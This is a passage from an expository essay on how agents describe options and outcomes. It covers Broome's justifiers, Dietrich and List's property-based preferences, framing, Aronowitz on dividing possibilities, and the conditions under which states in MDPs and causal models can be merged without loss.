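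I think Jeffrey and Bolker made a solution to the problem of abstraction possible but didn't provide one. They showed that a consistent theory of choice doesn't need complete worlds and that an agent may value a coarse description directly, but they didn't say which descriptions she should use or what she should do when her values at different levels disagree. When the film-goer's value for a French film doesn't match the average of her values for easy and hard French, the averaging rule requires her to change at least one of her figures, but any of them could be mistaken.

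## Preferences based on the properties of options

Jeffrey's theory lets an agent value a French film or a friendship directly, but it does not limit which differences between outcomes she may care about. John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that without some limit, even the requirement of transitivity would not constrain her preferences.

### Maurice's holidays

In Broome's example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home. (Turning them down for Rome seems cultured to him.) His preferences form a cycle, yet he has a sensible reason for each.

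We can remove the cycle by splitting one outcome. Let H₁ be staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and H₂ staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. Maurice's preferences are then

H₁ ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H₂,

where ≻ means "is better than". This ordering is transitive, and it saves Maurice in the same way that utility over histories saved the circular traveller.

Unfortunately, distinguishing outcomes by their alternatives can make any cyclic preferences consistent. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes Herb, an investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen"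 are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are consistent. The same step turns any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A into the ordering A₁ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A₂, where A₁ is A when the alternative is B and A₂ is A when the alternative is C.

Broome answers that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Equivalently, people may split outcomes as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates. If refusing the mountains is cowardly, H₂ is worse than H₁ and Maurice may distinguish them. If all Herb wants from Fiat shares is the return, no justifier separates buying them when he had one set of alternatives from buying them when he had another, because the return is the same.

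Broome's rule brings claims about value into a theory that was supposed to be formal. Decision theorists often follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself, and criticise only inconsistent combinations of preferences. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) reconstructs Broome's argument as a dilemma for these Humeans. They can accept his rule and admit that some single preferences are irrational, or reject it and allow every pattern of choice.

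The rule can also be hard to apply. In a variant from Filipović, Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly if he had just refused to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes the evening worse in a way he may rationally care about, which is what the rule was supposed to help us decide.

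The philosopher James Dreier looked for a test within the agent's own preferences. Maurice can imagine comparing H₁ with mountaineering, although nobody could offer him that choice. If he prefers H₁ to mountaineering but mountaineering to H₂, he evidently cares what he turned down. Someone who hadn't noticed the cycle may not have these preferences.

Mamou objects that, for some people, this test examines the wrong option. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but she loves skiing and Rome, and is homesick in Rome only when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem reasonable, yet they give her a reason to distinguish two versions of "Rome", not two versions of "home". A test that covered her would require people to examine every imaginary comparison of this kind.

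Mamou defends the Humean view by arguing that a decision problem is supposed to include everything relevant to the agent. Transitivity then applies to the problem as described, and standard theory does not determine whether the description is legitimate. This preserves the axiom but still requires a theory of good descriptions. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some kinds of decision.

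A Humean can at least require that a difference between two outcomes makes them distinct only if the agent really cares about it. Under this condition, we can already fault Herb if he is right that return is his only objective. To apply the condition in general, we need a model of what an agent cares about.

### Motivational states and the weighing relation

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive an agent's preferences from her motivating reasons and a ranking of combinations of those reasons. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give a version in terms of properties, which are features that an option may have or lack. The agent's motivational state, M, is the set of properties that matter to her at the time. Her weighing relation, written ≥, ranks sets of properties. Her preferences are property-based if a single weighing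 relation works in every motivational state, so that for all options x and y,

x ≽ᴍ y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}.

Here x ≽ᴍ y means that she finds x at least as good as y when she is in state M.

In their example, an agent chooses among four cakes, and her weighing relation is {sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }, where { } is the empty set.

| What matters to her | Her ranking of the cakes |
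|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, plain healthy, sweet unhealthy, plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness | Both sweet cakes tie, above both plain ones |
| Health | Both healthy cakes tie, above both unhealthy ones |
| Neither | All four tie |

Her preferences change from row to row, but the weighing relation stays the same. Two axioms characterise preferences of this kind:

- If two options have the same properties among those in M, the agent is indifferent between them.
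- If further properties begin to matter to her, and neither x nor y has any of them, she ranks x and y as before.

Suppose that for any two motivational states the agent can be in, she can also be in the state that contains only the properties common to both. Then her preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if they are property-based.

A third property, cheapness, helps illustrate the proof. Suppose that when sweetness and health matter to her, she prefers a sweet, cheap cake to a cake with none of the three properties. Sweetness is the first cake's only relevant property. Suppose also that when sweetness and price matter, she prefers the cake with none of the properties to a sweet, healthy cake, whose only relevant property is again sweetness. No weighing relation can rank {sweet} both above and below the empty set.

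The axioms rule this out, but only if she can also care about sweetness alone. In that state, the second axiom requires her to keep both preferences, since neither cake in the first pair is healthy and neither in the second is cheap. But the first axiom makes the two sweet cakes equally good, so she can't rank one above the third cake and the other below it.

Dietrich and List also consider a stronger version of the second axiom, which covers new properties that both options have as well as those that both lack. Under a stricter condition on motivational states, it makes the ranking of two sets independent of any properties added to both. But someone may like milk in tea and dislike it in tea with lemon. If she compares two cups with lemon, only one of which has milk, her preference reverses once the lemon begins to matter to her, even though both cups contain it. Dietrich and List generally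 defend only the weaker axiom, to allow for such combinations.

### Sen's polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen described a guest whose choices seem inconsistent because he is polite. In Mamou's version, a host offers two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples, he takes the small one.

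Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, handle such cases by letting a property belong to an option and its context together. The context, K, includes the menu and can include other circumstances. If P(x, K) is the set of all the properties that x has in context K, and M(K) is the set that matters there, the agent perceives x as

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K),

which is the set of properties that appear in both. She chooses an option whose set ranks at least as high as that of every alternative.

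For Sen's guest, let a fruit be "greedy" if it is the larger of two fruits of the same kind on the menu.

| Menu | Relevant properties | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Big apple, orange | {big apple}, {orange} | Big apple |
| Orange, small apple | {orange}, {small apple} | Orange |
| Small apple, big apple | {small apple}, {big apple, greedy} | Small apple |

The ranking {big apple} > {orange} > {small apple} > {big apple, greedy} explains all three choices. It also predicts that he will take the orange if the host offers all three fruits.

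The extra property allows him more patterns of choice. Three fruits make four menus with more than one option, three pairs and one trio. If he always picks exactly one fruit from each menu, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns. Only 6 of them fit a ranking of the fruits alone, and adding "greedy" raises this to 10. If every combination of a fruit and a menu counted as its own property, all 24 would fit.

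Dietrich and List prove the last point in general. If properties can be as specific as "this option on this menu", their theory can fit any choices, much as Shah's construction can fit any policy. They reply that classical choice theory has the same weakness if the options are described finely enough, and that every scientific theory needs auxiliary assumptions. Their auxiliary assumption is a list of properties that could plausibly affect the person's choices. Whether a yoghurt label has an odd number of letters, for example, would not be on the list.

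The theory also distinguishes two ways a context can reverse a choice. Pauline and William both avoid taking the last fruit of its kind. Each takes an apple from a basket with two small apples and one big banana. Then somebody adds a small chocolate-covered pear. Pauline still takes an apple, but the smell of chocolate makes William lose his inhibitions, and he takes the banana.

The same properties always matter to Pauline, though whether a fruit has one of them depends on the menu, while William's motivational state changes. If the options are simply fruits, both guests are irrational under classical theory, whereas Dietrich and List can call Pauline's behaviour sophisticated and William's a case of bounded rationality. They don't claim that the first kind of context-dependence is always sophisticated or that the second is always a case of bounded rationality.

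Pauline's choices are still open to criticism even if politeness explains them. Suppose she cares only about size and about not taking the last of a kind, and the basket contains two small plums and a big banana. The plums have the same relevant properties as the apples, so she has to take a plum. If she takes the banana, either this explanation of her choices is wrong or she has made a mistake.

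The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks what it means for a property to matter to someone. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. An observer could explain your choice by the colour of the cup, even though that wasn't your reason. Serving the coffee in a blue cup would help show which explanation is right, but there will always be other properties that nobody has varied. Dietrich and List suggest using verbal reports and physiological data as well as choices, and preferring explanations with few properties. The problem is smaller for someone who is deliberating, because she can often tell whether she cares about the taste or the colour of the cup.

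### Lancaster's characteristics

Economists had explained preferences for goods by the goods' properties long before this. In standard consumer theory, consumers rank bundles defined by the quantity of each good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Kelvin Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) instead proposed that people want goods for their characteristics. If x lists the quantities of goods and the matrix B gives the amount of each characteristic in a unit of each good, the consumer gets characteristics z = Bx and maximises a utility function U(z) within a budget.

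Suppose £1 of rice provides 3 units of energy and 1 of protein, and £1 of lentils provides 1 of energy and 3 of protein. Spending 50p on each gives 2 units of both. A shop then introduces a grain that provides 1.8 units of both for £1. People who care only about energy and protein, and want more of each, won't buy it, however they weigh one against the other. If the price falls to 75p, £1 buys 2.4 units of both, and some people will switch. We couldn't have predicted these choices from a ranking of bundles of rice and lentils, because it doesn't include the new grain.

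Dietrich and List, who cite Lancaster as a precursor, claim the same advantage for their own theory. Lancaster's characteristics come in measurable amounts, and a good has them regardless of which other goods are available. Dietrich and List's weighing relation uses properties that an option either has or lacks. These can include politeness, which can depend on the other options available, and the properties that matter to the agent can change.

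### Preferences that depend on description

A change in wording can also alter a choice. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. About 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When the certain programme was described instead as one in which "400 people will die", only 22 per cent chose it.

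Dietrich and List can represent such framing effects because they allow two properties with different descriptions to apply to exactly the same options, as "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" do. They follow the common view that framing works below the level of reason, and attribute its effects to a change in the motivational state.

José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects in *Frame It Again* (2020). His main example is Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be rational because each description engages different values and emotions, and in a complex decision a single description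 may not reflect them all.

The standard objection is that a rational agent's preferences should not depend on how she describes an option when she knows that the descriptions are equivalent. Any reason for Agamemnon to follow Artemis's will is also a reason for him to kill his daughter, since these are the same act. He should therefore weigh all the reasons together and reach one verdict. As long as he has two, he can't use his preferences to decide what to do.

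The weighing relation makes the disagreement more precise. It ranks {obeys} above {fails the fleet} when obedience and the fleet matter to Agamemnon, and {fails the fleet} above {kills} when his daughter and the fleet matter. Neither ranking determines how {obeys, kills} compares with {fails the fleet}, and the axioms allow either to rank higher. So his divided preferences needn't be confused, but they don't settle the comparison he most needs to make.

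Bermúdez's case is persuasive as advice on how to deliberate, because considering an act under several descriptions can reveal reasons that a single description obscures. It gives less support to a final choice that still changes with the wording after the person has considered all those reasons. It also doesn't justify the choices of most participants in the disease experiment, since simple subtraction shows that if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die.

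### How an agent divides up possibilities

Dietrich and List separate what an agent notices from how she ranks it. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that we can't fully separate what people care about from how they divide up possibilities. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans a meal, which may lead to a different dinner than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life.

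Suppose engineers build an agent to walk through hedge mazes, first fixing its rewards and then working out which simplified map leads to the best plans for the least computation. The map reflects the agent's values, but anyone who already knows the rewards and the circumstances learns nothing more about those values from it. If humans divided up the world in this way, their divisions would also merely reflect their values.

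Aronowitz argues that these divisions have other sources, including past values, language and general habits of perception. In a 2018 experiment by Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which is where French tends to use a new verb. People can't easily rebuild such divisions each time their values change, because their memories depend on the existing ones. A person's divisions therefore contain information about what she cares about that her present rewards don't supply, and they affect what she does. Aronowitz takes this as a reason to count them as part of valuing.

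Another of her characters, Hamza, always picks the option that is best for birds. He needs new windows and considers only whether to buy single or double glazing. Suppose each kind kills the numbers of birds shown below in a year, and four fifths of the windows in each row are clear.

| Window | Clear | Visibly coated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single glazing | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Double glazing | 8 | 1 | 6.6 |

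Hamza chose double glazing and expected 6.6 deaths. If he had divided his options into clear and coated windows, he would have chosen coated windows and expected at most 2 deaths. He knew that coated windows were safer but didn't use this knowledge to divide his options.

According to Aronowitz, if Hamza regularly divides the world in ways that leave birds out, he is ambivalent about them, whereas on the usual view he cares fully about birds and has thought badly about windows. He could become more coherent by changing either how he divides the world or his explicit values. Similarly, a man called Zaid, who has picked up his brother's bird-related distinctions without caring about birds, gains some reason to start caring, though Aronowitz is not sure that this verdict is intuitive.

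The video experiment concerned language and perception, and Aronowitz has found no study of whether past values survive in people's present divisions. A habit of sorting also need not express a value. A cook who has worked for years in a kosher restaurant might ask "meat or dairy?" at home without ever having cared about the rule. But Hamza's case does show the weaker point that we can't tell what an agent's values will lead her to do until we know which questions she asks. This applies to agents with limited time and memory, but Aronowitz exempts ideal ones.

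### Changes in what matters

If the motivational state never changes and contains only properties of the options themselves, Dietrich and List's theory reduces to a familiar one in which each option maps to a set of properties and the agent ranks the sets. The agent in Turner's gridworld that cared only about shapes is an example. The weighing relation is slightly weaker than a utility function, because it ranks the sets without assigning the numbers an agent needs to evaluate gambles.

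The theory adds more when the motivational state can change. In one example, two players each get £2 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £3 and the other player nothing. One player ranks outcomes by the total of the payoffs that matter to her. If only her own payoff matters, defecting is better whether the other player cooperates (£3 against £2) or defects (£1 against £0). If both payoffs matter, cooperating is better in both cases (£4 against £3, and £3 against £2). Her preference changes because the other player's payoff has come to matter to her, while her weighing relation stays the same.

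Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, distinguish preference changes that come from learning from those that don't. Explaining every preference change as a response to new information about more finely described outcomes would require the agent to have beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of outcomes. If she learns in the standard way, she must also have already given those outcomes some probability, and she can't keep switching back and forth between preferences, because each piece of information permanently rules out some outcomes.

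Learning also couldn't explain why someone would guard against his own future preferences. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the tempting properties of wine to matter to him once he is inside. His weighing relation doesn't change when he goes in, so it can't by itself justify preferring the judgement he makes outside. To justify that preference, we need to say which properties ought to matter to him.

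Dietrich and List allow standards that can restrict either the relevant properties or the weighing relation. In a self-interest theory, for example, only properties that affect the agent count, while in a utilitarian theory the welfare of everyone affected counts. Broome's demand for a judgement about value therefore applies here too, but to a specific list of properties that people can inspect and dispute.

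A Humean could try to avoid that judgement by asking how the man would rank drinking and abstaining if everything that ever matters to him mattered at once. This would give him a standard of his own. But he may never be in that state of mind, and the weighing relation need not rank sets of properties that he never has to compare.

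## When states can be merged without changing the best choice

In Dietrich and List's theory, an agent is indifferent between options that share every property that matters to her. But when she plans ahead, she can't always treat two situations that share these properties as one, because situations that are equally good now may lead to different results later. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked out exact conditions under which states in Markov decision processes (MDPs) can be merged without changing the best choice.

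The conditions are useful because the number of states grows quickly as a model becomes more detailed. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. A state gives the robot's location (five values), the tidiness of the lab (five values) and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has asked for coffee. This makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, and each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. More detail tends to improve predictions but makes plans harder to compute.

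### Bisimulation

Suppose we sort the states of an MDP into groups. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group meet two conditions for every action a:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and

Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a) for every group G,

where R is the immediate reward, T is the probability that the next state is s′, and each sum runs over the states s′ in G. Merged states must therefore yield the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group. They needn't lead to the same detailed states.

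In the office model, the tidiness of the lab has no effect on the mail, the coffee or the robot's movements. If the user doesn't care about tidiness either, we can merge all states that differ only in tidiness, which reduces 400 states to 80.

To find the coarsest bisimulation, we start by grouping states with the same rewards and then split any group whose members lead to different groups. In the toy world with the window, suppose that it rains at the next moment with probability 0.3 whatever the weather is now. The occupant minds only when rain comes in, so we start with "rain comes in" in one group and the remaining three states in another. The table gives the probability that rain comes in at the next moment from each of those three states.

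| State | Leave the window | Move the window |
|---|---|---|
| Raining, shut | 0 | 0.3 |
| Dry, open | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dry, shut | 0 | 0.3 |

"Dry, open" differs from the two states with a shut window, so it needs its own group. Those two have the same probability of leading to each of the three groups, so no further splitting is needed. The occupant needs to know the weather only while the window is open. If rain tended to persist, opening the window would be riskier on a wet day, and no two of the four states could share a group.

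If an agent plans with these groups instead of the individual states, the best policy it finds is also best in the detailed model. With one step left, merged states have the same reward for each action, so they have the same value. With two steps left, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, and both are again the same across merged states. The same argument extends to any number of steps.

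So a decision remains the best one when the states are described in more detail if the old descriptions form a bisimulation of the new states. Adding a rug that affects nothing and that the occupant doesn't care about gives the toy world eight states but leaves the same three groups. A bisimulation does for an MDP roughly what Savage wanted from a microcosm.

### Weaker conditions

Bisimulation preserves more than the best choice. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five conditions for merging states from strictest to loosest, so that any grouping that meets one condition also meets all the looser ones. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the conditions and the main results. The value of an action is the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes that action now and then follows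 some policy.

| What merged states must share | Does planning with the groups always find a best policy? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of reaching each group | Yes |
| The value of every action, whatever policy follows | Yes |
| The value of every action if the best policy follows | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | No |

Two small examples show how the first three rows differ. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 now, another gives a reward of 1 a step later, and the agent doesn't discount. With no choices to make in between, the two states have the same value under every policy, but they are not bisimilar because their immediate rewards differ. Now suppose one state leads to a choice between rewards of 5 and 0, and another to a choice between 5 and 3. An agent who will choose well can treat these states alike, since it gets 5 from either,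 but a bad choice gives 0 in the first and 3 in the second.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower rows with a grid world. A state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a counter and a colour coded as a number. Besides moving, the agent can take two actions that never help it. It can raise the counter, which always carries a penalty of 1, or raise the colour, which carries a larger penalty the higher the colour already is.

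An agent who preserves the value of every action can ignore the counter but has to keep track of the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for raising the counter. An agent who preserves only the best action and its value can ignore the colour too. If the counter and the colour each have 100 possible values, every position on the grid corresponds to 10,000 detailed states. The first agent can merge these into 100 states, and the second can merge them into one.

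In this world the best action depends only on the horizontal position, but an agent that plans using only the horizontal position finds a worse policy.

### A gamble in two merged states

Suppose an agent is in one of two equally likely states and has to choose between a safe payment of 6 and a gamble. The gamble pays 10 with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other.

| | Good odds | Poor odds | Merged |
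|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe payment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best available | 9 | 6 | 6 |

An agent who merges the states values the gamble at 5 and always takes the payment of 6. An agent who can tell them apart gambles when the odds are good and takes the payment when they are poor, for an average of (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5. Merging the states lowers the average by 1.5. Although 5 is the gamble's correct average value, no policy that treats the two states alike is worth more than 6.

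How much is lost by merging the two states depends on the safe payment. If the payment is 9.5, taking it is the best choice in both states and is worth the same in both, so merging them loses nothing, even though the gamble's odds differ so much between them.

If the payment is only 0.5, gambling is best in both states, though it is worth 9 in one and 1 in the other. The states now share only their best action. An agent who merges them still makes the right choice once she is in either state, but she can make the wrong choice about which one to enter. Suppose the state with good odds has an entry fee of 1 and the other is free. With the detailed model, she pays the fee and ends up with 8 on average. With the merged model, she values both states at 5, so she avoids the fee and ends up with 1 on average.

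The best plan, paying the fee and then gambling, never requires her to act differently in the two merged states. She misses it because the coarse model leads her to choose an entrance for the wrong reason. Abel (2020) makes the general point in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that a grouping has to allow for a good policy, but that this doesn't guarantee an agent will find one.

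A coarse model also needs a weight for each state in a group, and the weights in each group must add up to 1. Abel defines the coarse rewards and transition probabilities as weighted averages of the detailed ones. In a bisimulation the weights make no difference, because the quantities being averaged are equal. In the original gamble, with a safe payment of 6, they do. If w is the weight on good odds, the gamble seems to be worth

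9w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 8w,

which is more than 6 when w is above 5/8. An agent who sets w at 0.8 when the two states are in fact equally likely will value the gamble at 7.4, take it every time and get 5. In longer problems, how often each state occurs can depend on the agent's own policy, so weights that are right for one policy may be wrong for another.

Haddawy and Doan (1994), in *Abstracting Probabilistic Actions*, avoid choosing weights by giving a coarse action a range of probabilities. The gamble then succeeds with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and is worth between 1 and 9. Since 6 lies within that range, the agent knows that the coarse description doesn't settle the choice. A safe payment of 9.5 lies above the whole range, so she can reject the gamble without asking which state she is in. (Rough limits played the same role in the ferry problem.)

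Haddawy and Doan also merge actions. Their planner can send a load of tomatoes by a mountain road, where the weather affects the driving time, or by a valley road, where some tomatoes may spoil in the sun. It can treat "drive" as a single action whose range of outcomes covers both roads. *Theoretical Foundations for Abstraction-Based Probabilistic Planning* (Ha and Haddawy, 1996) extends the method to whole plans and gives each one an interval of expected utility. If the best case for driving were worse than the worst case for some other plan, the planner could discard both roads at once. But simpler ways of computing the intervals make them wider, and wide intervals are likely to overlap, in which case the planner can't rule out either plan this way.

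### A bound on the loss

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that conditions that require exact matches offer no savings where no two situations are exactly alike. Ngo described the real world that way. The paper therefore studies states that are only similar.

Abel's thesis includes a bound on what this costs. Write Q*(s, a) for the value of action a in state s if the agent chooses optimally afterwards. Suppose that we merge two states s₁ and s₂ only if

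|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

Then in every detailed state s,

V*(s) − Vᶲ(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

Here V*(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards from s under the best policy, and Vᶲ(s) is the total the agent actually gets by following the policy that is best in the coarse model. ε is the largest difference in action values allowed within a group. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, which is between 0 and 1. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

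Averaging over a group changes the value of an action by at most ε at each step, and these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) when discounted. The agent may overvalue one action and undervalue another by that much each, so the action she picks falls short of the best by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). She can make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives the bound its second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

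If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 2, and the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If γ is 0.99, the bound is 200, but the highest possible total is only 100. The bound is informative only if ε is less than (1 − γ)/2. An agent who cares about the distant future therefore needs very similar states for the theorem to limit her loss, though her actual loss may be far below the bound. When Abel tried different values of ε in several standard problems, larger values gave fewer groups and larger losses, at rates that varied by problem.

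Similarity also doesn't determine a unique grouping. Suppose ε is 0.01 and three states differ only in the value of one action, which is 0, 0.008 and 0.016 respectively. The second state can join either of the others, but all three can't share a group. One remedy is to round every action value up to a multiple of some number d and merge the states whose rounded values match. This gives definite groups and a bound with d in place of ε, but it can separate two states whose values are almost equal but fall on either side of a multiple of d.

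A more basic difficulty is that the test requires Q*, and anyone who knows Q* has already solved the detailed problem. Checking for bisimulation, by contrast, requires only the rewards and the transition probabilities. Walsh and colleagues suggest finding Q* for a few sample problems, noting which features mattered in any of them, and ignoring the rest in new problems of the same kind. This method may drop a feature that matters if the samples are few or the new problem is unusual.

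### Abstraction between causal models

The conditions so far apply to a fixed list of actions. Work on causal models covers the more general question of when a coarse description correctly predicts what would happen if somebody changed something. A structural equation model has an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of other variables and background factors. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values. In a model of a lamp, for example, removing the bulb sets "the bulb is lit" to false, whether the switch is on or off.

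Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define an exact transformation between a detailed and a coarse model. It uses two maps. One, τ, takes each detailed state to a coarse state, and the other, ω, takes each permitted detailed intervention i to a coarse one. The models are consistent if, for every such i,

τ(P under i) = P′ under ω(i),

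where P and P′ are the probability distributions in the detailed and coarse models. The left side intervenes on the details and then coarsens the result. The right side coarsens the intervention and then carries it out in the coarse model. In a model of a heated gas, for example, we could work out how heating changes the motion of every molecule and then calculate the temperature, or reason about the temperature directly. If the models are consistent, both routes give the same answer.

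Rubenstein and colleagues give total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, as an example of a failure. Researchers once put patients on diets that changed their total cholesterol to find out how it affected heart disease. Some found that raising total cholesterol increased the risk, and others found that it reduced the risk. According to the medical consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it.

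Suppose a patient has 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL. One diet raises LDL to 150 and another raises HDL to 70. Both bring the total from 180 to 200, but the first increases the patient's risk and the second reduces it. "Raise total cholesterol to 200" therefore has no definite effect on heart disease, and no coarse model that uses only the total can match both diets. (Genetic studies have cast doubt on whether HDL itself protects the heart, but the example requires only that the two kinds have different effects.)

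In other cases, a total can be a good causal variable. Suppose two reservoirs supply the farms of Ann and Ben (an example adapted from a more general one by Rubenstein and colleagues). Each unit of water from the first reservoir adds one sack of grain to Ann's harvest and two to Ben's. Each unit from the second adds three sacks to Ann's and none to Ben's. A unit from either reservoir adds three sacks in total, so a coarse model in which total water determines total grain gives the correct total harvest for every release.

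Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations are too easy to find, because the right choice of probabilities can hide real differences, and so can choosing ω separately from τ. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains how probabilities can do this: if several states are equally probable, τ can shuffle them and still satisfy all the required equations, even if the result makes no causal sense.

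Two fair coins show how this can happen. Let the coarse model also contain two independent coins, but let τ set its second coin to heads exactly when the two real coins differ. All the probabilities match, even after someone sets the first real coin to heads or tails. But turning over the first real coin always changes whether the two real coins differ, while in the coarse model the first coin has no effect on the second. This mismatch would show up in the probabilities if the second real coin were biased. If it landed heads with probability 0.9, the real coins would differ with probability 0.1 when the first was heads and 0.9 when it was tails.

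Beckers and Halpern propose increasingly strict definitions. They first require that the match not depend on a lucky choice of probabilities, and then that τ determine which coarse intervention corresponds to each detailed one. The strictest definition, constructive abstraction, divides the detailed variables into separate sets and has each coarse variable summarise one set. This excludes the coin trick, because the second coarse coin depends on both real ones. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful definition in practice. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) starts from one of the stricter definitions because exact transformations are too flexible.

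*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines strong abstraction, another of Beckers and Halpern's stricter notions, without restricting the type of causal model. It also drops Rubenstein and colleagues' requirement that if one intervention includes another, as removing two light bulbs includes removing one, the coarse counterpart of the first must include the coarse counterpart of the second.

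Whether a merger is consistent depends on which interventions are permitted. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 people vote on a proposal, and a campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and each advertisement affects all members of a group in the same way. The coarse model records only the number of votes for the proposal in each group and the outcome. This reduces 2⁹⁹ voting patterns to 34³ = 39,304 combinations of group totals.

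The model works for a campaign manager who can only choose advertisements. It has no clear counterpart for the action "persuade voter 3", which fixes one vote but leaves the group's total open. A canvasser who can talk to individual voters would therefore need a more detailed model than the manager, even if both wanted the same result.

### Causal similarity and what matters to the agent

The second condition for a bisimulation resembles Rubenstein and colleagues' condition for causal models. Acting in the detailed world and then finding the group that the resulting state belongs to must give the same probabilities as acting in the coarse world. Their definition has no counterpart to the first condition, which concerns rewards. It compares two models' predictions, which can be correct and still omit what the agent cares about.

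In the farm example, two units of water from the first reservoir give Ann two extra sacks and Ben four, while two units from the second give Ann six and Ben none. The coarse model correctly predicts six extra sacks either way. Someone who cares only about the total can use it without loss, but Ann can't if she cares about her own harvest, even though both have the same causal knowledge and the model is equally accurate for both.

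The lab's tidiness affects nothing else in the office, so we can leave it out and still predict the mail and the coffee perfectly. But if the user wants a tidy lab, the merged states no longer have equal rewards, and the robot can't plan for the lab with only 80 states.

The gap is especially wide for protocol abstractions. A grouping based on physical effects would merge the state in which Ben bought the house from Ann with the state in which he took it from her by a forgery that nobody remembers. For somebody who cares who holds the title, signing the house over to Ann changes the owner in the first state but not in the second. The rewards for that action therefore differ, so a bisimulation has to keep the two states separate.

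We could treat value as another effect by adding the agent's utility to the causal model as a variable and requiring the coarse model to predict it. The consistency condition would then separate Ann's harvest from Ben's and the bought house from the stolen one. This is a convenient way to write the requirement down, but the equation for the new variable has to come from the agent's preferences, since no experiment on the reservoirs or the house would reveal it.

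For an agent who plans ahead, merged states must matter equally both in themselves and in what they make possible. The occupant of the toy world is equally content with the window open or shut on a dry day, but the two states carry different risks of a wet floor, so they can't be merged.

States can sometimes be merged for a particular decision even if they aren't causally similar. When the safe payment was 9.5, the agent could merge two states in which the gamble had very different odds. If the payment fell to 6, that merger would lower her expected payoff. By contrast, states grouped by a bisimulation can still be merged under any new rewards that are equal within each group, because the transition probabilities have not changed. An agent who expects her preferences to change therefore has a reason to keep causal distinctions that her present choice doesn't require.

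Beckers and Halpern accept that what counts as an inessential difference is to some extent in the eye of the beholder. Their theory and the theory of bisimulation can tell an agent whether a proposed merger respects the causes and the values she has specified. Neither can tell her whether she has specified the right values. (Natural latents, which a later section discusses, are an attempt to find variables that agents with different models would share.)

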